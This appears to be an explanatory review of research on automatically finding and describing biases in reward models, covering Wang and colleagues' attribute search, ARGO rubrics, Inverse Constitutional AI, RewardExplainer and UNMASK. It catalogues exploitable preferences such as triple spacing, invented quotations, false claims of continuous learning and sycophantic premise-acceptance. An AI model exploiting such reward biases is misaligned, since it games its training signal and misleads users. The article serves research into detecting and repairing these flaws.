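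Rewriting twice would not fix another problem in the printed pairs, which is that adding an attribute can make a response much longer. When a user asked how to sneak into a sold-out concert, the original response was "I can't fulfill that request." The rewriter added a sentence about the common mistakes that get people caught, which lengthened the response from five words to 29. The rewriter was instructed to keep the approximate length, but that is impossible when adding this attribute to a five-word refusal. Several other originals are also bare refusals, including two of the three printed to test advice to see a mental health professional.

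The reward model may favor advice about getting caught, or it may penalize bare refusals, in which case almost any extra sentence would have raised the score. The double-rewrite estimate would be just as ambiguous, because removing the sentence restores the bare refusal. A better control would be to add a harmless sentence of the same length, such as an offer to help with something else, and see how much of the gain remains. Whatever the result, the reward model's preference would still meet the definition of a bias, because the judge would still prefer the response without the advice. But a developer would need to know which explanation was right before trying to fix it.

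### From score differences to a verdict

Even with perfect edits, an average over a few hundred pairs could be above zero by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a t-test for each rewriter:

t = mean difference / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how widely they scatter. A large t means the average is large compared with its uncertainty. The test converts t into a p-value, the probability of an average at least this high if the attribute had no effect. The tests are one-sided, so the reward model's test counts only evidence that the model favors the attribute, and the judge's test counts only evidence that the judge disfavors it.

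This gives three p-values for each candidate, one from each rewriter. Wang and colleagues wanted to call something a bias only if it appeared with at least two of the three, since one rewriter might have made a mistake. They used a partial conjunction test, which puts the p-values in order, p₁ < p₂ < p₃, and reports

p = 2 × p₂

The smallest p-value isn't used, so one rewriter alone cannot make the result significant. The doubling is needed because, if the effect is real with at most one rewriter, at least two of the p-values are due to chance. p₂ can then be very small only if at least one of those two is very small, and there are two ways for that to happen.

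The Bonferroni correction deals with a similar problem across candidates. Someone who tests 17 useless attributes has 17 chances of a lucky result, so the correction multiplies each p-value by 17. The search covered far more than 17 attributes, but only the 17 finalists need to count because the final test used prompts that were not used in the search. Wang and colleagues then required a corrected p-value below 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge.

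One candidate, tested on prompts about invented events, is that the response claims to have run a search and reports the findings. Its average effect was 2.68 points with GPT‑5 mini as the rewriter, 0.19 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 with Grok 4.1 Fast. The p-values calculated from the printed margins of error are practically zero, about 0.11 and about 0.0006, respectively. Doubling the second smallest p-value and multiplying by 17 gives about 0.02. This is above 0.01, so the candidate fails, although its average effect over the three rewriters is more than a point. The long bullets for TikTok fail on the reward model's side in the same way, despite an effect of 6.37 points with GPT‑5 mini.

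Wang and colleagues describe the correction in two ways. In the appendix text, they apply it within each prompt topic, which would multiply this candidate's p-value by two, because only two of the 17 candidates belong to the topic of invented events. In the caption of the results table, they multiply by 17. The printed p-values fit the caption, since the table lists 0.021 for this candidate and the correction by topic would give about 0.0025.

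The choice makes little difference. Correcting by topic would make the reward model's preference significant for this candidate and for one about adding notes to Python code, but both would still fail the judge's test. Ten of the 17 candidates pass both tests under either version of the correction, including triple spacing, the invented quotation and the advice to see a mental health professional.

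These p-values account only for error from which prompts and responses happened to be sampled. If every rewriter also tidied the text, and this raised the score by a tenth of a point, a large enough sample would make that increase highly significant.

The tests also treat the reward model and the judge separately, which matters for two of the ten: encouraging a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence, and describing the slips that get people caught. In both cases, the reward model clearly preferred the versions edited by GPT‑5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the judge clearly dispreferred those edited by GPT‑5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Both tests were passed because each requires a clear result for only two of the three rewriters, and the averages over all three still meet the definition of a bias. But the reward model and the judge clearly disagreed about the same edits only when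 GPT‑5 mini had made them.

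## Searching for descriptions automatically

The 17 candidates in the final test came from a search that used language models to write the sentences and measurements to choose which ones to keep. Researchers had already used this method to describe how two collections of text differ.

### Proposing and checking

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, take two collections, such as spam and ordinary text messages, and look for the description s that maximises

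CA(s) = probability that x₁ fits s better than x₀ does

where x₁ is a random text from the first collection and x₀ is a random text from the second. CA stands for classification accuracy. It is high if someone who knew only the description could tell which text came from which collection.

Nobody can try every possible sentence, so GPT‑3, an early OpenAI language model, reads five texts from each collection and proposes descriptions. Repeating this with different texts gives 60 proposals. Five texts can easily be unrepresentative, so a second model, the verifier, checks each proposal on 400 random pairs, and the five best are kept. On 54 datasets that came with human descriptions, a small GPT‑3 without a verifier produced a matching or close description only 7% of the time. Adding the verifier alone raised this to 31%, training the proposer raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised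 it to 76%.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a second requirement in a follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. A description must still be true more often of one collection than the other, but it must also be relevant to a goal the user states, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They measured the difference on half of the texts, which they had held out from the search, so that a description could not succeed just by fitting the examples that inspired it.

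A sentence can also serve as a parameter in a statistical model. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing a set of sentences and numerical weights that together make the observed texts as probable as possible. Gradient descent, the usual way to fit such a model, can't adjust a sentence a little at a time. The researchers therefore replace each sentence with a direction in the space of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), adjust the direction, and ask a language model to write a new sentence describing what the texts furthest along it have in common. The program then repeatedly replaces whichever sentence contributes least. On a set of encyclopedia entries, the method described the category "athlete" as "sports", which picked out nearly the same entries. It did less well with "artist", which it described as "music".

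In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) came closer to the reward model problem by comparing two language models' responses to the same prompts. They looked for axes, such as "formal to friendly", that met three criteria: two judges agree on which response is further along the axis, the axis separates the two models, and it helps predict which response users prefer. In practice, they discarded axes that failed either of the first two criteria and assumed that the rest mattered to users, because they had asked the proposer for useful ones. They then showed the proposer the pairs of responses that the current axes misclassified and asked it for new axes. In conversations where users compared Llama‑3‑70b with other models, the resulting axes identified which model wrote a response 80% of the time and predicted the user's choice 61% of the time.

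Dunlap and colleagues also compared their results with ten differences between GPT‑3.5 and human writers that 200 annotators had helped to identify. The search found most of them but missed that GPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, also a GPT model, shares this weakness. A search for reward model biases could likewise miss faults that its proposer can't detect.

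These systems all study texts without changing them, so they can't distinguish a property that causes a difference from one that merely accompanies it, as the 2023 paper warns. Wang and colleagues keep the proposer but test its suggestions by editing responses. They also give each candidate attribute two scores. R(A) is the number of points the attribute adds, and J(A) is the judge's win rate for responses with the attribute. An attribute counts as a bias only if R(A) is high and J(A) is low.

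### Writing the first candidates

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, because a preference may exist on one topic but not another. For each topic, a language model generates concrete situations, and another writes several prompts for each. Wang and colleagues had considered real conversations, but found it hard to extract coherent groups of prompts that covered many topics and weren't toxic.

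Six open language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, then answer the prompts. They sample at a setting that produces varied answers, and the program discards any answer longer than 1,024 tokens. The reward model scores the rest.

Next, a language model reads several scored responses to one prompt and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. The program first reverses the scores by subtracting each one from the highest in the group, so three responses about limescale that really score 2.8, 1.2 and −0.5 are shown to the language model as 0, 1.6 and 3.3. The language model then has to list specific, general features that are more common in the low-scoring responses, which are really the ones the reward model scored highest. The search needs undesirable features, and the reversal is meant to prime the language model to name them. If it had to explain why the same responses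 did well, it would probably mention their clarity or detail instead of looking for faults.

The proposer also isn't told that the scores come from a reward model under investigation for biases. If it knew, it might propose well-known biases such as length and flattery regardless of what the responses looked like, because its training data contains many papers on the subject. Wang and colleagues think this would make the candidates less varied.

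Withholding the purpose from the proposer is reasonable, though Wang and colleagues offer it as a hunch. In the 2023 experiments, telling the proposer the user's goal made its descriptions correct 12% more often on artificial problems and relevant 31% more often on real ones, but those goals supplied information that the texts lacked. In one kind of problem, two collections differed in both language and topic, and only the goal indicated which difference the user cared about. The goal "Find reward model biases" would instead point the proposer to biases that are already known. Running the proposer with and without the goal would be an easy way to test whether withholding it helps.

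The program pools the suggestions from many prompts. A language model then groups those that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group, leaving up to 64 candidates for the topic.

### Selecting and varying them

The search then runs for five rounds. The first round tests the initial candidates on 16 prompts and keeps up to 16 of them. In each later round, a language model writes four variations on each survivor, after seeing the earlier candidates it came from and the other survivors. The survivors and their variations together make up to 80 candidates, and another grouping step removes duplicates. Each of these rounds tests the candidates, including the earlier survivors, on a new sample of 32 prompts.

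GPT‑5 mini adds each candidate attribute to responses, and the reward model scores the results. The program drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest R(A), but never drops one with a positive R(A). The judge, which is the expensive part, then compares only the remaining pairs. The program drops up to 30% more, starting with the highest J(A), but keeps any candidate that the judge disprefers.

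The last step selects candidates using two scores. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto frontier. The program selects this frontier, then the frontier of the remaining candidates, and so on until it has filled the available places. If only part of a frontier fits, the program takes the candidates with the highest R(A). The fifth round keeps 10 candidates instead of 16.

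This procedure doesn't require choosing how many points of reward are worth a given drop in the judge's win rate. It also keeps some candidates that look like failures, and the triple-spacing bias came from two of them.

### How a typo led to triple spacing

On the topic of political events and figures, one sampled response happened to contain a typo. The proposer suggested spelling errors as an attribute, and three rounds of variation followed. The scores below come from the prompts the search used in each round.

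| Step | Candidate | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spacing | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The original suggestion was wrong, since adding spelling errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points on average, and repeated words lowered it even more. A search that kept only attributes the reward model already favoured would have discarded it at the start.

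Repeated words could stay in the search despite their poor reward score because the search selected candidates near the frontier. The judge never preferred a response with repeated words, so J(A) was 0.00, the best possible score. Another candidate could dominate repeated words only by matching that score and having a higher R(A). Repeated words therefore had a good chance of being selected once they had survived the 40% cut. The next variation, extra spacing, was the first that the reward model favored.

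Triple spacing then lowered R(A) from 0.91 to 0.41, but it also lowered J(A) from 0.22 to 0.03. Neither version dominates the other, so both could stay. The drop in R(A) may be noise. In the final test, the margin of error for triple spacing with GPT‑5 mini was 0.30 points on roughly 250 pairs. With 32 pairs and the same scatter, it would be about 0.8, larger than the 0.50 drop.

The first step of the search can propose only features that occur in at least some of the sampled responses, so it was unlikely to propose triple spacing. The variations took the search beyond the samples, but the result also depended on one chance typo, so a second run on the same topic might never have led to triple spacing.

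### Ten biases of Skywork-V2-8B

After the fifth round, Wang and colleagues tested the surviving candidates on prompts that the search had not used, with all three rewriters. They pooled the results and kept a candidate if R(A) was above 0, J(A) was below 0.5 and both results were significant at the 0.05 level after correction. This usually left zero to five candidates per topic. They then removed near-duplicates by hand, along with any attribute they did not consider undesirable to people.

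The search could cover up to 6,400 candidates, 320 on each of 20 topics. The 17 that remained came from seven topics, and ten of them passed the final test on another set of unseen prompts. The ten appear below, with scores averaged over the three rewriters.

| Topic of the prompts | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a citation | +1.21 | 0.13 |
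| The assistant's consciousness | Explains technical terms in short parentheses | +1.72 | 0.34 |
| The assistant's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously from interactions | +0.79 | 0.12 |
| Opinions on politics | Opens by claiming to be objective and unbiased | +1.27 | 0.39 |
| Opinions on politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.16 | 0.02 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.56 | 0.22 |
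| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Suggests a mental health professional in case of distress | +2.82 | 0.21 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Encourages gathering evidence | +1.21 | 0.33 |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | +1.47 | 0.20 |
| Unethical behaviour | Describes the slips that lead to discovery | +1.19 | 0.34 |

Some of these are clearly faults. An assistant's claim to learn from each conversation is usually false, and users don't want invented quotations. The case against short explanations in parentheses is weaker, because the judge still preferred the version with them about a third of the time.

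The two attributes for unethical behaviour, a checklist for reporting someone to the police and a list of the mistakes that get people caught, serve opposite purposes, yet the reward model favours both. A penalty for bare refusals could explain both, but not triple spacing, which adds no words. Wang and colleagues found triple spacing the most surprising of their results, and it is also one of the hardest to explain away.

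The other seven candidates failed for different reasons. On questions about politics, including a sentence on "what would change my view" raised the reward by 1.71 to 3.08 points, but it failed the judge's test because the judge preferred it with one rewriter and dispreferred it with the other two. Offering a silent version of each TikTok idea also failed only the judge's test. Two candidates, including the long bullets for TikTok, failed only the reward model's test. They had probably passed validation because it averaged across the rewriters, so a large effect with one rewriter could raise the average enough to pass.

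"Hope this helps!" must have passed the judge's test on the validation prompts to be tested on the final prompts, where the judge showed no preference for or against it. Reusing the validation results as the final ones would have left it on the list of biases.

### Deep and flat search

Five rounds of variation are more complicated than writing 320 candidates at once and keeping the best. To see whether the extra rounds help, Wang and colleagues compared three configurations with the same total number of candidates:

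| Configuration | How it reaches 320 |
|---|---|
| Five rounds, 4 variations per survivor | 64 + 4 × (16 × 4) |
| Three rounds, 8 variations per survivor | 64 + 2 × (16 × 8) |
| One round (flat) | 64 + (64 × 4) |

The flat search also uses variations, but it writes them before testing anything, so the scores can't guide them.

A good result should contain strong biases that are not all the same bias in different words. A search that returned "triple spaces", "three spaces" and "extra-wide spaces" would otherwise get credit three times. Wang and colleagues therefore report the diversity-adjusted bias strength, which counts only attributes that passed validation and whose J(A) falls within a threshold ℓ:

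DABS(ℓ) = sum over i of R(Aᵢ) × (1 − the highest similarity between eᵢ and any earlier eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the sentence that describes attribute Aᵢ. The similarity of two sentences is the inner product of their embeddings, which is close to 1 when the sentences mean nearly the same thing. The first attribute counts in full because there is no earlier attribute to compare it with.

Suppose a search returns three attributes, all within the threshold ℓ. Triple spacing comes first and contributes its full R(A) of 1.2. Double spacing has an R(A) of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.9 to triple spacing, so it contributes 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1. Claiming to learn from interactions has an R(A) of 0.8 and a similarity of at most 0.2 to the other two, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The total is 1.94, compared with 3.0 without the similarity penalty. If the judge's win rate for the third attribute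 were 0.35 and ℓ were 0.3, that attribute would drop out and the total would be 1.3. Wang and colleagues plot the measure for every threshold from 0 to 0.5, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single choice of ℓ.

The penalty depends on how similar the wording is, regardless of cause. A checklist for the police and a list of ways to get caught would therefore count as two fairly distinct discoveries, even if the reward model gives both higher scores just because they extend a refusal.

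The five-round search did best, the three-round search came second and the flat search came last. This order was roughly the same across the six topics, out of 20, that produced attributes that passed validation. But Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, because of the cost, and they say firm conclusions would need more runs. One run per configuration is weak evidence because a single typo can decide whether a topic yields its most striking bias.

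The result also doesn't isolate the benefit of variation. Before duplicates were removed, the two searches did similar amounts of testing, with about 11,300 combinations of a candidate and a prompt in the five-round search and 10,200 in the flat one. But the five-round search retests its survivors on new samples, so candidates that did well by luck tend to drop out. The flat search tests each candidate once, on 32 prompts, and sends its top ten to validation, including any that did well by luck. A flat search that used some of its tests to recheck the leading candidates would show how much of the advantage comes from the new sentences.

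The three methods also repeat their searches for different purposes. Dunlap and colleagues direct the proposer to the cases that their current axes fail to explain, and the 2024 method replaces its weakest sentence, so both are meant to cover more of the data. Wang and colleagues vary their best candidates, which works well for refining those candidates but is more likely to miss a bias that resembles none of them.

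### Training the proposer

Wang and colleagues limited their experiments to the Skywork-V2 family because of the cost of the judge. *RewardExplainer* applies automatic search to three other reward models, one of them a smaller relative of Skywork-V2-8B. It is a successor rather than a replication because it uses the test results differently. Wang and colleagues use a candidate's scores only to guide later candidates in the same run, whereas *RewardExplainer* uses them to change the proposer itself.

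The proposer is a language model with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate GPT‑4o's explanations of why one response scored higher than another. It then writes several explanations for each new pair of responses. A rewriter tests each explanation by adding the described property to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. A second round of training makes the proposer more likely to write explanations like the successful ones and less likely to write the others.

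Training the proposer helped with all three reward models. In the best case, the share of explanations that succeeded in both directions on unseen pairs rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT‑4o. Across all combinations of proposer and reward model, the share after training was between 38% and 48%. More than half of a trained proposer's explanations are therefore wrong, or at least unconfirmed, so each one still needs testing.

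*RewardExplainer* also uses a different method to decide which preferences are biases. GPT‑5.5 helped filter the explanations for properties that seemed unrelated to the quality of a response, so the decision depends largely on how a description sounds. One of the six suspected biases was a preference for precise ranges of uncertainty. Such ranges are good if the assistant has grounds for the numbers but bad if it made them up, and a description that mentions only the ranges doesn't distinguish the two cases. Measuring J(A) on edited pairs would at least show which kind the reward model rewarded.

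## Rubrics, explanations of single comparisons, and executable tests

Each of Wang and colleagues' ten results is about how much adding a single attribute to a response raises its score on average. Other researchers also describe reward models in ordinary sentences, but they make different kinds of claims, and evidence for one kind may not support another.

In the limescale example, the 120-word response B scored 2.8 and the 40-word response A scored 1.2. One researcher might write grading rules to describe the whole reward model, such as "usable steps matter most, then accuracy, then tone". These rules are right if a person who followed them would rank most pairs as the reward model does. Another researcher might explain this one result by saying that B won because of its numbered list. That could be true even if lists lower the score on most other prompts, and B could have won because of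 its advice even if lists add 0.3 points on average.

### A rubric for the whole reward model

Developers often give a judge a rubric, a written set of grading criteria to apply to responses. They usually write it themselves. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, instead searched for the rubric that makes a judge agree with an existing reward model. They call the method ARGO, for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, and it needs only black-box access. It looks for the rubric that minimises

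average over pairs of KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the first response being preferred, and q is the probability that the judge gives when it uses the rubric. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If p is 80%, a judge at 60% has a divergence of 0.09 and a judge at 40%, which picks the other response, has 0.33. A judge at 99% has 0.43, even though it picks the same response as the reward model. The rubric therefore has to convey how strong a preference is as well as its direction.

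The judge never changes. A second language model, the policy, writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a training set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like those that led the judge to match the reward model's preferences most closely. At each step, the program also updates the policy's prompt with feedback on which earlier attempts worked.

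Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on reward models trained on the choices of two groups of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. One of the best rubrics for Population A puts relevance and concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy, with deliverables "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favours accepting the user's premise and confidently confirming the user's hint. The rubric for Population B favours exact answers with few extras and refusals of under 60 words, and it penalises invented details and false claims such as "email sent". A language model trained against Population A's reward model could learn to deliver exactly what users ask for, with mistakes they would notice only on a closer look.

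Sodhi and colleagues point out that the two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics may differ because of the data rather than the people. Scoring the same pairs with both reward models would separate the two explanations.

They also tried a reward model for the appearance of web pages. The rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography and less to whether the page worked. In the example they print, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons.

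### Simpler rubrics and what they leave out

The rubrics for Population B became simpler over 1,000 training steps. In the first 200, they were full of overrides, such as limiting the overall grade to 3 for an invented citation, however good the rest of the response was. In the next 400, typical rubrics used percentages, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. In the last 400, most of the overrides and percentages disappeared, leaving the judge to combine the criteria at its discretion. Sodhi and colleagues drew the boundaries between these stages roughly at the two sharp rises in accuracy. They think the early rules were too easy to misapply.

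The later rubrics are easier to read, and a judge using them imitates the reward model better than before, but the rubrics alone describe the reward model less fully. A developer can no longer look up how much accuracy counts against brevity, because the judge now determines that.

In an appendix, Sodhi and colleagues compare two sets of rubrics for Population A. At the end of training, rubrics trained to match the reward model's preferences were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained to match the users' original choices. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, giving the rubrics a cleaner target.

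That may be right, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the post, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, and the appendix does not specify which labels were used to calculate the 64%. If they were the reward model's, the rubrics trained on users' choices were tested on labels that only the other rubrics had been trained to predict. If they were the users' own choices, noise would have limited the score, since people often disagree about which response is better. In either case, the gap does not show that the more accurate rubrics describe the users better.

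Even at 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four. A preference that decides one pair in a hundred can change the accuracy by at most one point, so a search for overall agreement would probably miss something like triple spacing. A single rubric also can't easily express a preference that changes direction between topics. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that one rubric for a whole domain may be too coarse if it has to cover both sales reports and legal documents, and they propose adding criteria that depend on the prompt.

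A rubric can also agree with the reward model for the wrong reasons. In the earlier example, safety warnings lowered the score, but thorough responses usually had them. If a rubric told the judge to prefer responses with a warning, the judge would agree with the reward model on nearly two thirds of the pairs where only one response has a warning. ARGO can't detect this mistake because it measures agreement only on unedited responses.

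A criterion missing from the rubric may still affect the reward model's scores. If the judge already prefers polite answers, a line about politeness would not improve agreement, so the policy can leave it out. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how well the judge does without a rubric, so it is unclear how much of the 76% comes from the written criteria.

It is also unclear whether editing a rubric would fix anything. A developer could delete the line that excuses minor inaccuracies, then train a language model against the judge with the edited rubric. The language model might become more accurate or develop a new fault. Nobody has yet published that experiment for ARGO.

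### Describing the data instead

Agreement between a judge and a set of labels was already the goal of Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In constitutional AI, a judge follows a list of written principles, the constitution, to produce feedback for training. Findeis and colleagues start from existing feedback and look for the principles that best reproduce it:

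maximise agreement(original choices, choices of a judge that follows c), where c has at most n principles

A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, sees which one the annotator preferred, and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A judge then applies each principle to every comparison, and either votes for one response or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that don't help or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The 10% rule is meant to exclude overly specific principles, but it would also exclude most rare biases.

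Findeis and colleagues tested whether the method can find preferences a language model does not share by reversing every label in a dataset of human preferences. GPT‑4o wrote constitutions from 65 of the reversed pairs. When it followed them on 65 unseen pairs, it agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time, compared with 27% for a judge asked simply to pick the best response. The older GPT‑3.5‑Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. So agreement depends on the judge as well as on the written principles, and the same must be true of ARGO's 76% agreement.

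A constitution of this kind describes preference data, not a reward model trained on them, so it would miss any preference the reward model inherited from its underlying language model. The same procedure would describe the reward model if that model supplied the labels, which is close to what ARGO does. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) instead learns a rubric from preference data and uses it as the preference model, in place of a network's weights, so the judge is the only network left to explain.

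### Why one response beat another

*RewardExplainer* explains single comparisons, as Jiang and colleagues did with their list of 15 attributes. The explainer is the trained proposer described earlier, and its input includes which response scored higher. Its explanations are tested with the same two edits. ADD puts the described property into the losing response, and REMOVE takes it out of the winning one.

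A language model first searches both responses for phrases of up to five words that show the property. The pipeline keeps an explanation only if the property is clearly present in the winner and absent or much weaker in the loser. The rewriter then focuses its edits on those phrases.

For training, the explainer writes four sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. Those that pass both tests form a good set M⁺, and an equal number of the others form a bad set M⁻. The explainer then learns from the two sets by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

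−log σ(β[log(π(M⁺)/π₀(M⁺)) − log(π(M⁻)/π₀(M⁻))])

Here π(M) is the explainer's current probability of writing the set M, π₀(M) is its probability before this stage, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good set becomes more likely relative to the bad one. It has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, with the change in log-probability in place of the score.

The results below are for FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, on 300 unseen pairs with three explanations per pair. For the fixed attributes, GPT‑4o chose three from the list by Jiang and colleagues.

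| Source of the explanations | Passed ADD | Passed REMOVE | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT‑4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Trained explainer | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

An explanation passes a test if the score moves in the right direction by any amount, so an edit that moved the score at random would pass about half the time. The fixed attributes and GPT‑4o pass less than half the time on both tests, which random movement can't explain. A likely reason is that an explanation also fails when the pipeline can't apply it, for instance because both responses are equally clear. If so, part of the trained explainer's advantage may come from naming properties that differ between the two responses. That is useful, but it requires only careful reading, not knowledge of the reward model. Pass rates for only the explanations that reached the scoring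 stage would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

### Training on the test

*RewardExplainer* uses the same two tests to train the explainer and to evaluate it. But the evaluation uses new pairs, and GPT‑5 mini makes the edits instead of GPT‑5.4 mini, which made them for the training data. The explainer therefore can't succeed by memorising pairs or by exploiting a quirk that only GPT‑5.4 mini has.

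But it could still learn to write explanations whose edits raise the score for some other reason. In one printed example, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the explanation is that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. The losing response was muddled and at one point suggested that cattle have wings. For the ADD test, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. This edit did more than change the order, because it added a clear, correct answer that the response had lacked. The REMOVE edit is better evidence, because it moved the answer to the end of the winning response without changing it much, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

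Another explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that ask which type of wave the user means. The losing response ended with an odd question about water waves on the moon. When the rewriter replaced that question with the clarifying one, the score rose by about 2.5 points, but some of the increase may come from removing the moon question. Removing the clarifying question from the winning response lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

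A second rewrite can partly correct these off-target changes. They are more harmful in a training signal, because the explainer learns to write more of whatever kind of explanation passes. The evaluation uses the same editing procedure with a rewriter from the same company, so it would probably reward many of the same mistakes. The gain from 35.6% to 48.4% is therefore probably somewhat inflated. It is hard to tell by how much without a test that the explainer was not trained on, such as edits made by people.

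The paper also uses two measures that don't involve edits. In the first, GPT‑5 mini graded how well the explanations captured the difference between the responses. The FsfairX explainer's average grade rose from 1.33 to 1.65 out of 2 after DPO. In the second, a judge sees an explanation and the two responses in random order and picks the response that fits the explanation better. It picked the winner 74% of the time before DPO and 92% after.

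That 92% shows that the explanations distinguish the two responses, which a good explanation must do, but it doesn't show that they are true. The explainer already knows which response won, so it can reveal the winner by describing anything that appears only in that response. For the limescale pair, "uses a numbered list" would lead the judge to B whether the reward model gave 1.6 points for the list or nothing.

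The ADD and REMOVE tests are much harder to pass by leaking, since the reward model has to score new text. This would be easy to check by telling the explainer that the wrong response won. If it then described the loser, the judge would presumably pick the loser about as reliably as it now picks the winner, but far fewer explanations should pass both edit tests.

*CDRRM* (2026) has a similar weakness in how it prepares training data for a rubric generator. A language model writes rubrics that reflect the differences between a preferred and a dispreferred response. A filter then keeps a rubric if a judge using it picks the known winner of the same pair, so a rubric that merely identifies the winner would pass. Inverse Constitutional AI and ARGO are less prone to this problem because they measure agreement on pairs that weren't used to write the principles or the rubric.

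### From single explanations to general ones, and to repairs

To find out what a reward model prefers in general, one could collect many explanations of single comparisons and summarise them. *RewardExplainer* did this with 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model, using two language models to help merge the explanations into 15 general preferences. One is for direct answers with few digressions, and another is for background and broader implications beyond the question. The reward model may well have rewarded brevity in one comparison and breadth in another, but these two descriptions don't predict which response it would favour in a new pair where one is brief and the other broad. Each general preference would need its own test over many prompts, as R(A) provides for an attribute.

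More practically, the researchers also used the explanations to repair the reward models. They looked at pairs where the reward model disagreed with a human label and kept the explanations that passed both edit tests. GPT‑5.5 helped reduce these to a short list of suspected biases. GPT‑4o then inserted each bias into responses that people had rejected and left the preferred responses unchanged. After filtering, each reward model had between 528 and 811 new pairs in which the worse response also had the suspected bias. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model on them.

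Any extra training might help, so they also trained a control on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether a model can resist superficial features. The figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
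| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B), RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B), JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted pairs helped in every row, but ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B came from the targeted pairs. For the small Skywork model, the targeted pairs added less than half a point on either test, which is too little to conclude much. Scores on a third benchmark, which measures general ability, changed by less than two points for all three models.

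Training on ordinary pairs made all three reward models worse at resisting sycophancy, by 2 to 5 points. With the targeted pairs, FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B improved slightly, and the Skywork model lost about 2 points instead of 3.

The control does not settle why the targeted pairs helped. Unlike ordinary pairs, they contain the biases that the explainer found, and GPT‑4o edited their rejected responses. The reward models might have improved as much with edits based on a standard list of biases, such as padding and flattery, or they might partly have learned to mark down GPT‑4o's style. Training on pairs made by the same procedure from a list written in advance would test whether the explanations were needed.

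### Replacing the sentence with a program

Every method so far relies on a language model to decide whether a response fits a description. *UNMASK* instead uses a short piece of code, called a predicate, that returns true or false for any text. For example, the predicate for "more than 300 words" counts the words, so it gives the same answer every time it runs on the same text.

GPT‑4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a description and a line of Python. Another language model checks the code against the examples and sends it back if it needs correcting. The program then runs each line of code on the whole dataset and uses Fisher's exact test, which measures how unlikely the observed association would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated. A correction for multiple tests limits the share of false discoveries, and each pattern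 must pass again on the 30% of the data that the first test did not use.

The odds ratio measures the strength of an association. In one part of RewardBench 2, the odds of rejection were 6.4 times as high for responses of more than 300 words as for shorter ones. About 82% of the long responses were rejected, which implies that roughly 42% of the shorter ones were. The table gives one pattern from each of the benchmark's six subsets.

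| Subset | Patterns found | Example | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
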